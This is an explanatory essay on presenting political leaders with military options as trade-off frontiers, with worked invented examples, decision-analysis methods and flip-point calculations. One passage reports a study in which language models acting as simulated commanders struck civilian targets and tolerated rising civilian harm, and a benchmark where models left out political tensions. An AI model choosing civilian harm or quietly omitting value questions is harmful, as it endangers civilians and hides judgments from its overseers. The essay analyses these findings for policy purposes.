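# Showing political leaders trade-offs instead of a single military recommendation

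## What a single military recommendation leaves out of sight

Political leaders considering the use of armed force rarely design the plan themselves. A commander's staff officers study the situation, draft several plans, compare them and recommend one. Armed forces now also use AI tools for parts of this work, including drafting and ranking plans. With or without these tools, a leader may see only one recommended plan and the reasons for it. The alternative is to show the leader the best available plans side by side, with the probable deaths from each and its probable effects on the risk of a wider war and on allied support, and to explain which priorities favour which plan. Advocates of this approach think it lets leaders see, and change if they wish, value judgments that military advice otherwise makes for them.

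Most of the vocabulary comes from decision analysis, the study of structured ways to make hard choices. An *option* is a complete plan that a leader could choose, which military staffs call a course of action. A *criterion* is a standard for judging the options, such as expected deaths. An *estimate* is a forecast of how an option will do on a criterion. A *weight* is a number for how much moving from the worst to the best end of one criterion's range matters compared with the same move on the other criteria. Events can prove an estimate wrong but not a weight, because a weight expresses a priority rather than a claim of fact.

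Suppose a hostile state is firing missiles at merchant ships, and a government has three possible responses. The figures are invented.

| Option | Expected deaths if the war does not spread | Chance of a wider war | Allies taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air strikes on the launch sites | 200 | 12% | 4 |
| Commando raid on the launch sites | 350 | 14% | 3 |
| Naval escorts for merchant ships | 500 | 4% | 7 |

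The raid is a *dominated option*, meaning that another option matches or beats it on every criterion and beats it on at least one. Air strikes beat it on all three, so a leader who cares only about these three criteria can rule out the raid. Air strikes and escorts make up the *trade-off frontier*, the set of options that no other option dominates. A leader cannot choose between these two from the estimates alone. Compared with escorts, air strikes would spare 300 lives, but they would add eight percentage points to the chance of a wider war and lose three allies. A staff that recommends air strikes has decided that the 300 lives matter more than the added risk and the lost allies, whether or not anyone wrote that down. *Sensitivity analysis* means changing the weights or the estimates to see whether the top-ranked option changes. A flip point is the value at which it does.

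### Where the value judgments enter

A recommendation to launch air strikes depends on value judgments about which options to consider, which criteria to use, how much weight to give each criterion, and how much risk to accept. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the alliance's guidance for its operational headquarters, provides for each of these judgments.

Planners first select the options by putting each draft through a set of viability tests, and they must repair or reject any draft that fails. Rejected options do not go to the commander. Some of the tests are technical, such as whether the plan is possible with the available time, space and resources. But the acceptability test requires planners to judge whether the likely gains are worth the expected casualties, collateral effects, societal impact and likely media reaction. An officer who believes that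 no shipping lane is worth 500 deaths would drop the escort option. The commander would then choose between the strikes and the raid without learning that there had been a plan with a third of the war risk.

The commander issues the list of criteria, which should reflect what he or she considers most important in light of orders from above. If the list omits allied participation, the comparison leaves out one of the two advantages of escorts, and nobody checking it would find a mistake.

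NATO planners weigh risk at the end, when they are directed to recommend the option with the highest probability of mission success that stays within the commander's risk attitude and acceptable costs. Read literally, this rule limits costs but doesn't favor lower costs within the limit. A plan with a 71% chance of success and losses just under the limit would beat a plan with a 70% chance and a tenth of the losses. Most commanders would presumably want to know about the second plan, and under NATO's procedure they usually can, because the staff briefs them on the comparison as well as on its own preference. People further up are less able to learn about it, because the concept of operations, the document that goes to the higher commander for review, develops only the option that the commander selected.

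### The comparison matrix

US forces plan under Joint Publication 5-0 (JP 5-0), *Joint Planning*, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* lists as the keystone document for joint planning. Under JP 5-0, the staff compares the options against a set of criteria in a matrix. In the weighted version, officers score each option on each criterion, multiply the scores by the criteria's weights and add up the results. In the plus/minus version, they mark each cell as an advantage, a disadvantage or neutral. A reader who simply counts those marks gives every criterion the same weight, even though the table shows no weights. NATO allows much the same range of methods, from free text to numbers, and lets the commander choose.

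An example in Army Chemical Review (2016), a US Army professional journal, shows how weighting the criteria can change the recommendation. Army staffs rank the options on each criterion, with 1 for the best, so the lowest total wins. Option A comes first on the more important of two criteria and option B comes first on the less important one. Without weights, they tie at three points each. If the staff doubles the ranks on the important criterion, A wins by four points to five. If it doubles the ranks on the less important one, B wins by the same score. A staff can do the latter by mistake, reasoning that the larger multiplier belongs on the least important criterion so that the important numbers stay small. It would then recommend the wrong plan by its own priorities, and a commander who saw only the winner could not notice. Ranks also leave out the size of the differences, so an option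 that comes second on deaths gets the same score whether it trails by ten lives or ten thousand.

The documents specify who sets the criteria more clearly than who sets the weights. According to Army Chemical Review, Army staff develop the criteria and the commander approves them. NATO wants planners to apply the same criteria and weights to every option but leaves open who picks the weights. In practice, then, the staff sets the weights under the commander's authority. The commander can also set the matrix aside, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe joint doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgment as paramount in all situations. An elected leader's priorities enter the matrix only indirectly, through guidance and directives passed down the chain of command.

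### The argument for showing trade-offs

The argument for putting the trade-offs in front of the leader has four premises.

Premise 1: Choosing between options takes two different inputs, estimates of what will happen and judgments of what matters more.

Premise 2: Experts are better than political leaders at the estimates.

Premise 3: In a democracy, elected leaders are the ones who answer for the judgments of what matters more.

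A single military recommendation combines predictions about what each option would do with a judgment about how much each outcome matters. A leader who accepts the recommendation also accepts that judgment without having seen it.

Conclusion: Advisers should show leaders the undominated options, the estimates for each, and the weights that would favour one or another.

DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021) state Premise 1 clearly in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*. The three US Air Force officers break a choice into listing the alternatives, defining the possible results, estimating how likely each result is, and deciding how much each is worth. They would give the first three steps mainly to algorithms and keep the fourth for people. One of their reasons is that machines estimate probabilities better than people do. This differs from Premise 2, which compares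 experts with political leaders. The officers also show that stating values lets a commander check them. If she gives 1,000 points to sinking an enemy aircraft carrier and minus 500 to losing a fighter jet, she should be indifferent between sinking one carrier at no loss and sinking two carriers while losing two fighters, since both come to 1,000. If she strongly prefers one of these, the points are wrong and she can correct them, which she could not do if she received only a recommendation.

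But the people who set values in their scheme are military commanders. Giving that role to elected leaders requires Premise 3, which rests on the principle of civilian control over the military rather than on decision analysis. It is hard to reject for a decision to start a war but less compelling for the choice of a flight path. Premise 4 is also too broad, because a commander who gets a full NATO briefing sees much more than a recommendation. It applies best to a president or cabinet that hears one proposal after the staff and the commander have finished comparing the options.

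The most serious objection is to Premise 1, because estimates are never free of values. Somebody has to decide whether the 200 deaths in the table include enemy soldiers, and whether they include people who die a year later because a port no longer works. Somebody must also decide how much evidence is enough to report that the hostile state fired deliberately, and a sensible threshold depends on which mistake would be worse. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI models on military planning, takes marks off a brief that treats a moderate-confidence attribution as confirmed fact. A tidy display could make the problem worse, because a leader who has reset the weights may believe that he or she controls all the values in the advice, when many of them are still built into the estimates in the table.

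The argument still holds, but this changes what a good display has to contain. The division of labour between expert and leader becomes a matter of degree, and the table needs the counting rules and the range of uncertainty next to each figure, which take time to read.

### The case for a single recommendation

Leaders ask for a single recommendation. A prime minister with no military training and a full day of other business wants to know what an experienced officer would do, and an adviser who answers with a table of scores has arguably declined to advise. A recommendation can also reflect things the officer knows that the scores would leave out, such as whether two units work well together or whether an ally's promise is likely to hold in the second month.

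A single recommendation has an author whom a leader, a parliament or an inquiry can question afterwards. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, want the Pentagon to designate one such accountable individual for every engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. A menu of options can make responsibility less clear. If escorts fail, the general can blame the president for choosing them, and the president can blame the general for listing them. A staff that wants air strikes can also manipulate the menu by surrounding them with plans nobody would choose.

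Third, the parts of a military plan depend on one another. Leaders who see criteria side by side may ask for the low death toll of one option and the low war risk of another, but each result depends on specific forces taking specific actions in a set order. NATO planners synchronise those actions phase by phase, check whether the forces can deploy and, when time permits, war-game the plan against an opponent's likely moves. A commander may order them to merge two options or develop a new one, but they must then repeat this work, and a crisis may not leave time for it.

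These are good reasons for advisers to commit to a recommendation, but weaker reasons to withhold the comparison. A general can sign a recommendation for air strikes and add that it rests on ranking 300 lives above eight points of war risk and three allies, so a leader who ranks them the other way should choose escorts. Both plans are complete, and the leader is now on record as well as the general. Presenting the comparison still takes time and attention, and both may be tempted to use the table to avoid responsibility for the decision.

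### Values inside AI advice

With a human staff, the leader can at least question the officer who weighed the trade-offs. In an AI tool, how the trade-offs are weighed may depend on a formula a contractor wrote or on tendencies a model acquired in training, possibly without any official ever having approved it as policy.

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes a proposed system that would compare options by criteria such as probability of success, estimated damage and reliability, and recommend the optimal one. Its interface would give reasons for each predicted outcome and show in which phase an option gains or loses its advantage. A commander could follow all of those explanations and still not know how much extra damage the formula allows for one more point in the probability of success.

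Even defining a single goal involves a trade-off. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, uses the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its designers had it maximise the probability of winning and ignore the margin, so it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a large one. This hardly matters in Go, but in war, as Simpson notes, the decision about what a system should optimise is likely to be highly consequential, and engineers make it even though the commander who follows the recommendation will be accountable.

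Vague objectives also hide how much of one goal is given up for another. In an illustrative case from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, a system generates strike options "optimized to minimize risk to civilians and friendly forces". Those two aims often conflict, because firing from further away can protect a pilot but endanger people near the target, so the software has to apply some weighting between them. Later in the same case, the only munition within reach has a larger blast radius. This time the system shows the trade-off to the officers, who should be the ones to make it. It reports the larger radius with a new estimate of collateral damage, and the officers weigh that against the risk that the target escapes.

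A trained language model may have no formula to inspect. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three models in charge of targeting. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. Across the models, the average score for tolerated civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These figures are a poor guide to any current planning tool, because newer models have replaced the ones tested and the simulations used the models as commanders rather than advisers. Drinkall's inference holds up better than the figures do. A military that picks one model over another is also picking how much civilian death to tolerate, even if the buyers compared only price and speed.

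Models can also hide a value question by leaving it out. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave 20 models the documents for ten fictional crises and asked for a mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines the problem before anyone drafts options. The best model met 62% of the experts' requirements. Across the main group of models, the pass rate was 58% for points stated outright in one document and 33% for judgments that a planner has to infer. About six in ten failures were omissions. The benchmark includes no human briefs, so it can't be used to judge whether officers would do better. The omitted points can be political. In a fictional Cuban crisis, one requirement was to notice the tension between protecting civilians now and preparing for a regime change that the political leadership had not yet approved. If a brief leaves that out, the options that follow may combine the two without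 saying so, and the president would have no false statement to challenge.

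## How a trade-off frontier is calculated and displayed

Suppose a rival state has seized an ally's island, and a government has four plans for getting it back. Its staff thinks all four are equally likely to succeed, so the choice depends on each plan's drawbacks. The figures in this example are also invented.

| Option | Deaths if the war stays limited | Chance of a wider war | Allies in support, out of ten | Scores (deaths, war risk, allies) |
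|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air strikes | 200 | 16% | 4 | 80, 20, 40 |
| Blockade | 600 | 4% | 7 | 40, 80, 70 |
| Raid | 400 | 11% | 5 | 60, 45, 50 |
| Ground assault | 700 | 12% | 4 | 30, 40, 40 |

The last column puts the criteria on a common scale from 0 to 100, where higher is always better. The ranges are 0 to 1,000 deaths, a 0 to 20% chance of a wider war, and 0 to 10 allies. Ten points therefore stand for 100 deaths, two percentage points in the risk of a wider war, or one ally.

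Testing for dominance doesn't require weighting the criteria. In the standard definition, given in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021), option x dominates option y if sᵢ(x) ≥ sᵢ(y) on every criterion and sᵢ(x) > sᵢ(y) on at least one, where sᵢ(x) is the score of x on criterion i. The raid dominates the ground assault because it would result in 300 fewer deaths, carry a slightly lower risk of war and keep one more ally. The blockade also dominates the assault. Air strikes do not, because they carry a higher risk of war than the assault, but one dominating option is enough to rule the assault out. Of the remaining three options, each beats each of the others on at least one criterion, so air strikes, the blockade and the raid form the trade-off frontier.

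The test covers only the criteria the staff has listed. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026), a paper on management decisions, warns that a frontier built on three performance measures can discard a cheaper plan that managers would prefer once they counted the cost. Likewise, if the ground assault would recover the island in a week and the other options would take months, adding a column for speed would put the assault on the frontier.

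### An option that no weights select

*Multiple Objective Decision Making* (Wall and MacKenzie, 2015), a textbook chapter from the US Naval Postgraduate School, teaches defence analysts to reduce several criteria to a single number, a "measure of effectiveness", on the grounds that people struggle to compare alternatives with more than three or four attributes. This number is usually a weighted sum, as in the weighted version of the JP 5-0 matrix.

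With equal weights, the blockade averages 63.3, the raid 51.7 and air strikes 46.7. With 70% of the weight on deaths, 20% on war risk and 10% on allies, air strikes score 64, the raid 56 and the blockade 51. The raid comes second both times, and no choice of weights puts it first.

No set of weights can give the raid the highest total. The midpoint between the scores of air strikes and the blockade is (60, 50, 55). The raid, at (60, 45, 50), equals this midpoint on deaths and is worse on the other two criteria, so its weighted total can't be higher than the midpoint's. The midpoint's total is the average of the totals for air strikes and the blockade, so at least one of those options always does as well as the raid or better. The raid could match the midpoint only if all the weight fell on deaths, and then air strikes would beat it by 80 to 60. Changing the ranges makes no difference because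 it only rescales the weights. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) gives the general theorem that if a mixture of other frontier options dominates an option, no set of positive weights will select it.

Yet a leader could easily want the raid. Suppose she will accept no more than 500 deaths and no more than a 12% chance of a wider war. The blockade and the ground assault both exceed the first limit, and air strikes exceed the second, so only the raid is left.

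Tossing a coin between air strikes and the blockade would give, on average, 400 deaths, a 10% chance of a wider war and 5.5 allies, which is at least as good as the raid on every measure. A defender of weighted sums could argue from this that the raid is a poor choice. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023), a survey of tools for making such choices, notes that the usual frontier can be the wrong set to show when decision-makers are free to randomise. If the same crisis came round every year, alternating between air strikes and the blockade would make sense. But a leader who faces it once will get either the 600 deaths or the 16% risk, not the average, so the raid is a reasonable choice if she most wants to avoid both.

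The result also depends on the assumption that scores rise in a straight line, so that going from 4% to 6% war risk is exactly as bad as going from 14% to 16%. Many leaders would disagree. Someone who finds anything up to about 12% tolerable might score the raid's 11% at 70 instead of 45. With weights of 50% on deaths, 30% on war risk and 20% on allies, the raid would then win with 61 points, against 58 for the blockade and 54 for air strikes. Wall and MacKenzie allow for curved scales like this. An analyst who asks about the shape of each scale before adding up the scores can therefore find that the raid comes out best, but a tool that adds straight-line scores will never rank it first.

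Some working software has this limitation. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a language-model interface for choosing between plans and tests it on the system that assigns couriers at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. That system accepts weights or an order of priority, but no limits on individual criteria. When a user asked for a solution between two earlier ones, the language model could only try intermediate weights. This worked well enough for couriers, where one request produced a plan with 177 minutes of delivery delay, between earlier plans with 144 and 368. But in the island example, a leader who asked for something between air strikes and the blockade would get one or the other every time, and might conclude that there was no middle course.

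### Searching through thousands of plans

Comparing every pair among four options takes only six comparisons. Ten thousand options require about 50 million, which is still easy for a computer. Producing the plans and estimating their consequences is harder, because a real plan combines many smaller choices. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes a planner built by Schubert, Hansen and colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. It places up to 16 platoons among 14 locations, which allows about two billion billion arrangements. The software simulates a few thousand of these and uses the better ones to generate others.

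The simplest way to search for a frontier is to repeat a weighted sum. An analyst picks a set of weights, finds the plan with the highest total by computer, records it, then changes the weights and starts again. If every weight is positive, each run gives a plan on the frontier. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) sets out this guarantee and explains that the runs are certain to reach the whole frontier only if it has no dents like the one the raid sits in. Dents are common when choices come in whole units, as when a government either sends a battalion or does not. *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) notes that in such problems this method may be unable to reach most of the frontier.

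Schubert and colleagues use only one set of weights. Their planner minimizes the enemy strength that breaks through, plus 0.2 times friendly losses, minus 0.1 times enemy losses. Enemy strength that breaks through is also strength the defenders failed to destroy, so each unit of it adds 1.1 to the total. Stopping one unit of enemy strength therefore lowers the total as long as it requires losing fewer than 5.5 units of friendly strength. A commander may think this exchange rate is right or far too high, but would have to work it out from the equations.

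Schubert and colleagues recognise that showing only the top plan leaves a commander little to do except accept or reject it. They group similar plans and display the best of each leading group, so the commander sees plans that differ on the map. But every plan was ranked by the same formula, so the display can't show what the planner would have proposed if the formula had given more weight to protecting the commander's own soldiers. Rerunning the planner with different weights would show this. A run with ten platoons took under eight minutes on average, so ten runs would take a little over an hour.

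Listing the top-scoring options under one set of weights is a poor substitute for changing the weights. *Tradeoffs within Representational Behaviors*, by Kewley, Argenta and McGroarty, describes a US Army-funded route planner for simulated units in training. The planner gave equal weight to how short a route was, how well concealed it was and how closely it followed orders. Its top 30 routes were nearly alike, so a staff officer who asked for three options would have received three very similar routes. The first really different route ranked 987th. Searching for the frontier instead produced 30 routes with a wide range of trade-offs.

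The constraint method finds options like the raid by optimising one criterion, capping the others, and then moving the caps. In the island example, an analyst might ask for the fewest deaths with war risk capped at 20%, which gives air strikes. Lowering the cap to 15% gives the raid, and lowering it to 10% gives the blockade. These three runs find the whole frontier. If two plans tie on deaths, the software needs a tie-break on the other criteria, or it may return a dominated plan.

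The drawback is the number of runs. Ten cap levels on each of two criteria make 100 combinations, and ten levels on each of five make 100,000. A single cap needs only one run per level. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) in effect uses a single cap to study defence against a swarm, fixing the number of defenders at each value from 1 to 70 and finding the best predicted result for each. The paper also shows that a wrong assumption about attrition shifts the entire curve and can lead planners to send too few defenders.

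Leaders who find caps too rigid can instead set a target for each criterion, and the software picks the plan whose worst shortfall is smallest. If the targets are the best scores any option reaches on each criterion (80, 80 and 70), the worst shortfall is 35 points for the raid, 40 for the blockade and 60 for air strikes, so the software picks the raid. Ceyhan notes that suitable versions of this approach can reach every point on a frontier.

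Evolutionary algorithms look for the whole frontier in one go. The best known is NSGA-II, which *Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2022) describes in detail. With a population of 100, it works roughly like this:

1. Create 100 varied plans and estimate how each does on every criterion.
2. Make 100 new plans by combining parts of existing ones and changing some details at random.
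3. Pool all 200 and sort them into layers. The top layer holds the plans that no other plan in the pool dominates. Set those aside, and the plans that nothing now dominates form the next layer, and so on.
4. Fill the next generation from the top layer down. When a layer is too big for the places left, keep the plans with the most space around them.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the plans no longer improve or the computing budget runs out.

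In step 4, the program measures the space around a plan by its *crowding distance*. It orders the layer's plans by their results on one criterion and finds the gap between the plan's two neighbours, then repeats this for the other criteria and adds up the gaps. The raid would survive the sorting because no other plan dominates it, and the sorting doesn't use weights.

NSGA-II only approximates the frontier, and it works less well as criteria are added. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (2022) proves that it can become drastically inefficient with three or more. Because the crowding distance treats each criterion separately, a plan can appear crowded by others that are far from it overall. Newer versions address this, for example by using the replacement measure in *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024). Kewley and colleagues found that NSGA-II spread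 their plans out by score but not by location, so one point stood for a large area of equally good positions. They changed the algorithm to reward distance on the map too, and in exchange accepted plans slightly off the frontier. This trade-off also seems sensible for a political leader, who will care whether two options are different operations but probably not whether one scores slightly below the optimum.

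### Two Australian studies

Several defence organisations have built tools around frontiers. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, describes two, ARIES and WSTAT, that return a set of best answers instead of one. A more recent Australian tool helps decide which military capabilities to invest in. Nguyen, Widjaja and Coutts presented it at a conference in late 2025, in *Multi-objective and multi-stage optimisation for force structure design*. The tool uses a network of probabilities to estimate how improving "force packages", such as air combat units with their aircraft and crews, would raise the chance of meeting military objectives. Each package can improve by one of five amounts, so 20 packages allow about 95 trillion combinations, and the real problem has a few hundred packages. The tool searches these combinations with NSGA-III, a successor to NSGA-II that uses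 a set of reference points to spread its search, and by default it stops after at most 50,000 evaluations.

Users of the Australian tool can set limits as well as objectives. In one example, they ask to raise an effect from 33% to around 70%. In another, they limit changes to 20 packages because funding everything would cost too much. The tool then shows them a table of three options. All the figures in the paper are fictitious, and the tool is for long-term investment, not for a crisis. Still, it shows that limits and frontier search can work together in software that defence staff use themselves. A frontier for a problem this large would normally contain many more than three options, so a minister should ask how the three were chosen.

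*Multi-Objective Robust Decision-Making Approach to a Joint Problem under Deep Uncertainty* (Turan, Kahagalage and Elsawah, 2026) studies a hypothetical case modelled on Australia's plan to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines. The goal was to find recruitment and promotion policies that kept as many submarines as possible available while spending as little as possible on surplus crew. The search used a version of NSGA-II. It ran 750,000 evaluations in about 24 hours of processor time and found 28 strategies on the frontier.

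The team then tested those 28 strategies in 20,000 scenarios with different rates of people leaving the navy and different delivery dates. Only six kept an average of at least five submarines available in 80% of the scenarios. The search had used a single best guess about the future, and most of the strategies it found depended on that guess. When the team judged each strategy on 25 scenarios during the search, all 29 strategies it found passed the same test, but the search took about 225 processor hours. For leaders, fragile strategies are a more serious problem than an inefficient algorithm, because a table of 28 "best" strategies looks like a wide choice even when 22 of them fail the test.

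### What each display makes easy to see

A *scatter plot* puts one criterion on each axis and shows each option as a dot. It is the best display for showing the shape of a trade-off between two criteria. With the deaths score along the bottom and the war-risk score up the side, air strikes are at the lower right, the blockade is at the upper left, and the raid is a little below the straight line between them. Readers who know what this dent in the frontier means can see why a weighted sum never ranks the raid first.

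But each plot shows only two criteria. On a plot of war risk against allies, the blockade beats every other option, so the plot shows no trade-off. Showing every pair takes three plots for three criteria and 21 for seven. Lines between the dots can also mislead. *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) joins its results with straight lines to compare driving software, which is reasonable for that purpose. In a military briefing, a line from air strikes to the blockade would suggest intermediate plans that do not exist.

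*Parallel coordinates* give each criterion its own vertical axis, place the axes side by side, and draw each option as a line across them. If the good end of every axis is at the top, a dominated option's line never rises above the line of the option that dominates it, so the ground assault's line runs below the raid's all the way across. *How to Read Many-Objective Solution Sets in Parallel Coordinates* (2017) explains that conflict between criteria is also easy to see because the lines cross. Between the axes for deaths and war risk, the line for air strikes falls from 80 to 20 while the line for the blockade rises from 40 to 80. Between war risk and allies, the frontier options stay in the same order, so their lines do not cross.

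This makes the order of the axes important. With war risk in the middle, a reader can't directly see the conflict between deaths and allies. Turan and colleagues had only two criteria, so their 28 lines are readable, but Osika and colleagues' plot, with four criteria and many solutions, is already cluttered. Highlighting a few lines helps, although someone has to decide which ones.

A *colour-coded scorecard* is a table with options as rows, criteria as columns and each cell coloured, say, green, amber or red. It is probably the easiest of the three to brief, since most leaders know how to read a table. It keeps the original units, so the leader sees 400 deaths instead of a score of 60, and it has room for a range of uncertainty beside each figure. It is worse at showing the shape of a trade-off, and its colours depend on value judgments. Whoever sets the boundaries between colours influences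 the choice without changing any estimate or weight. If amber ends at 11.5%, the raid is amber on war risk and the ground assault is red, although their estimates differ by only one percentage point. If amber ends at 15%, both are amber.

For a choice between three or four options, the best starting point seems to be a scorecard with the actual figures and a scatter plot of the most important trade-off. Parallel coordinates are more useful to the staff who must first narrow a few hundred plans to those three or four. Only experiments can show whether any of these displays improves decisions.

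### Why most options end up on the frontier

Dominance rules out fewer options with each criterion a staff adds. If two options are equally likely to win on each criterion, and the criteria are independent, the first has a 1/2ᵐ chance of winning on all m of them. The second has the same chance, so the probability that either dominates the other is 1/2ᵐ⁻¹. That is one in four with three criteria, one in 64 with seven and one in 512 with ten.

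Allmendinger and colleagues tested how the number of criteria affects the frontier, using randomly generated problems with 1,024 possible solutions each. Fewer than 5% of the solutions were on the frontier with two criteria, about half with seven, and more than 99% with 20. Real criteria are rarely independent. Dominance is more common when they tend to move together and less common when they conflict. In the island example, the frontier options with less war risk also keep more allies, so adding the allies column to the other two doesn't change the frontier.

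Unless two options tie exactly, a new criterion can add options to the frontier but cannot remove any. This makes it easy for staff to protect a favourite plan. An officer who likes the ground assault only has to find one thing it does best and propose that as a criterion.

*Ordering Is Not Deciding* (2026) argues against relying on frontiers because they lose their power to narrow the options. It adds that decision-makers want the plan that best fits their interests, not a set of undominated plans. This second objection has less force in politics, where the purpose of showing a leader the frontier is to leave the final choice open. The first is harder to answer, because nobody can brief a president on 500 options, and in Ceyhan's tests, problems with three criteria had frontiers averaging nearly 5,000 points. Someone has to shorten the list, and each way of doing so favours some priorities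 over others. Keeping the best plan on each criterion gives the leader only extremes, and would leave out the raid. Keeping the plans with the highest weighted totals brings back the weights that the frontier was supposed to avoid.

It is better to ask the leader for limits before the search, as the Australian tool allows, and to group similar plans afterwards. Even then, the briefing should state how many frontier options the staff left out and the rule they used to exclude them. Otherwise, the leader will be choosing from a list already shortened according to someone else's priorities.

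## How to find the weights and estimates that reverse a recommendation

Suppose the staff planning to recover the island recommends air strikes, having given deaths a weight of 0.65, war risk 0.20 and allies 0.15. To find out how much the advice depends on those weights, the leader's own advisers need the formula behind it. It is probably the additive value formula, which Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, describe as the most common model in this kind of analysis:

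V(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + wₙsₙ(x)

Here V(x) is the total for option x, sᵢ(x) is its score on criterion i, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. The weights sum to 1. Air strikes get 0.65 × 80 + 0.20 × 20 + 0.15 × 40 = 62. The raid gets 55.5, the blockade 52.5 and the ground assault 33.5.

Adding up scores like this makes sense only if the criteria are *mutually preferentially independent*, meaning that the amount of one criterion a leader would give up for another does not depend on how the options do on the remaining criteria. *Selection of Air Combat Tactics using a Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis Model* (Jalovaara, 2021), a Finnish thesis, makes this assumption to compare fighter tactics by the chance of killing enemy aircraft, the chance of surviving and the economical use of missiles. The assumption would fail for a commander who cares about saving missiles only when the aircraft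 carrying them are likely to come home.

A prime minister's weights might depend on how many allies she has. With seven allies, she might accept 15 extra deaths to cut the chance of a wider war by one percentage point. She might accept 40 if she had only two, because a wider war would be much more frightening. Her advisers can check by asking how many extra deaths she would accept in each case. If her answers are far apart, no fixed set of weights describes her priorities, and the calculations below would mislead her.

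### Flip points for the weights

Compared with the blockade, air strikes score 40 points more on deaths, 60 fewer on war risk and 30 fewer on allies. Their overall lead is 40 times the deaths weight, minus 60 times the war-risk weight, minus 30 times the allies weight. With the staff's weights, this lead is 26 − 12 − 4.5 = 9.5 points.

The weights must add up to 1, so changing one means changing the others, usually in proportion. If the deaths weight is w, the remaining 1 − w is split between war risk and allies in the staff's ratio of four to three, and air strikes lead by 40w − 47.1(1 − w). This lead reaches zero at w = 0.54. The same method gives the other two flip points.

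| Criterion | Staff's weight | The blockade wins if the weight is |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.65 | below 0.54 |
| War risk | 0.20 | above 0.31 |
| Allies | 0.15 | above 0.35 |

The raid ranks second at the staff's weights, but no weights can put it first, so the blockade is the only rival that matters here. O'Shea, Deeney and colleagues (2026), in *Weight stability intervals for multi-criteria decision analysis using the weighted sum model*, give an exact method for finding how far each weight can move before the ranking changes, without trial and error. But a ranking can change lower down, so it is worth checking whether a change reported by software affects first place. In the island example, the raid and the blockade swap second and third place when the deaths weight falls to 0.59, which doesn't matter to a leader who will carry out only one plan.

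British civil servants already have to do something similar when they appraise public spending. HM Treasury's guide, *The Green Book 2026*, calls flip points "switching values" and tells officials to calculate them for the preferred option and include them when presenting the shortlist. There is no obvious reason to require less of military planners than of road planners, although military planners have less time.

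### Restating the weights as exchange rates

A finding that the blockade ranks first if war risk has a weight above 0.31 is hard to use. A leader can't tell whether 0.31 is a lot without knowing the scales, and most people have no opinions about weights.

An exchange rate is the amount of one criterion that offsets one unit of another under a given set of weights. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off the same way, as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another. The staff's weights can be converted to exchange rates by comparing how much one unit of each criterion changes the total score. The deaths scale covers 1,000 deaths, so each death subtracts 0.1 points on that scale and 0.065 points after weighting. Each percentage point of war risk subtracts 5 points on its scale and 1 point after weighting. Dividing 1 by 0.065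 shows that one percentage point of war risk is equivalent to about 15 deaths under these weights. By the same arithmetic, one ally is equivalent to about 23 deaths.

The choice between the two plans now fits on one line. The blockade would cost 400 more lives, lower the chance of a wider war by 12 percentage points and keep three more allies. It wins if

12 × (deaths per point of war risk) + 3 × (deaths per ally) > 400.

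At the staff's rates, the left side is about 254, so air strikes win. If an ally is still valued at 23 deaths, the blockade wins once a percentage point of war risk is valued at more than about 28 deaths. If a point of war risk is still valued at 15 deaths, an ally would have to be valued at about 72 deaths for the blockade to win.

Leaders can judge these figures more easily because they can compare them with things they know. At 15 deaths per percentage point, raising the chance of a wider war from zero to 100% would be as bad as about 1,500 extra deaths. At the flip point, it would be as bad as about 2,800. A leader who thinks a wider war would kill 50,000 people can see that the staff's rate is far too low for her, even before she considers what else the war would destroy. She could not have seen this from the weights alone, because 0.20 looks reasonable next to 0.65. HM Treasury recommends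 the same kind of check for benefits that nobody can price. Officials work out how much the benefit would have to be worth to justify the project, then use past evidence to explain whether that value is likely.

The exchange rate has two drawbacks. It relies on the same straight-line scores as the weighted total, and it states in writing how many lives an ally is worth. Some politicians would rather not have their names next to that figure, although the weights already imply it.

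### The range trap

Suppose an officer changes only the deaths scale, so that it runs from 0 to 2,000 instead of 0 to 1,000. Air strikes now score 90 on deaths instead of 80, and the blockade scores 70 instead of 40. With the same weights, air strikes total 68.5 and the blockade totals 72. The recommendation has reversed, although the estimates and the leader's priorities have not changed.

Stretching the scale halved the penalty for each death. One percentage point of war risk now counts as much as about 31 deaths, and one ally as much as about 46, double the earlier rates. Any upper end beyond about 1,576 deaths would reverse the result. The same reversal can happen without the officer intending it if the staff sets the upper end by the worst plan on its list and a hopeless plan with 2,000 expected deaths is added.

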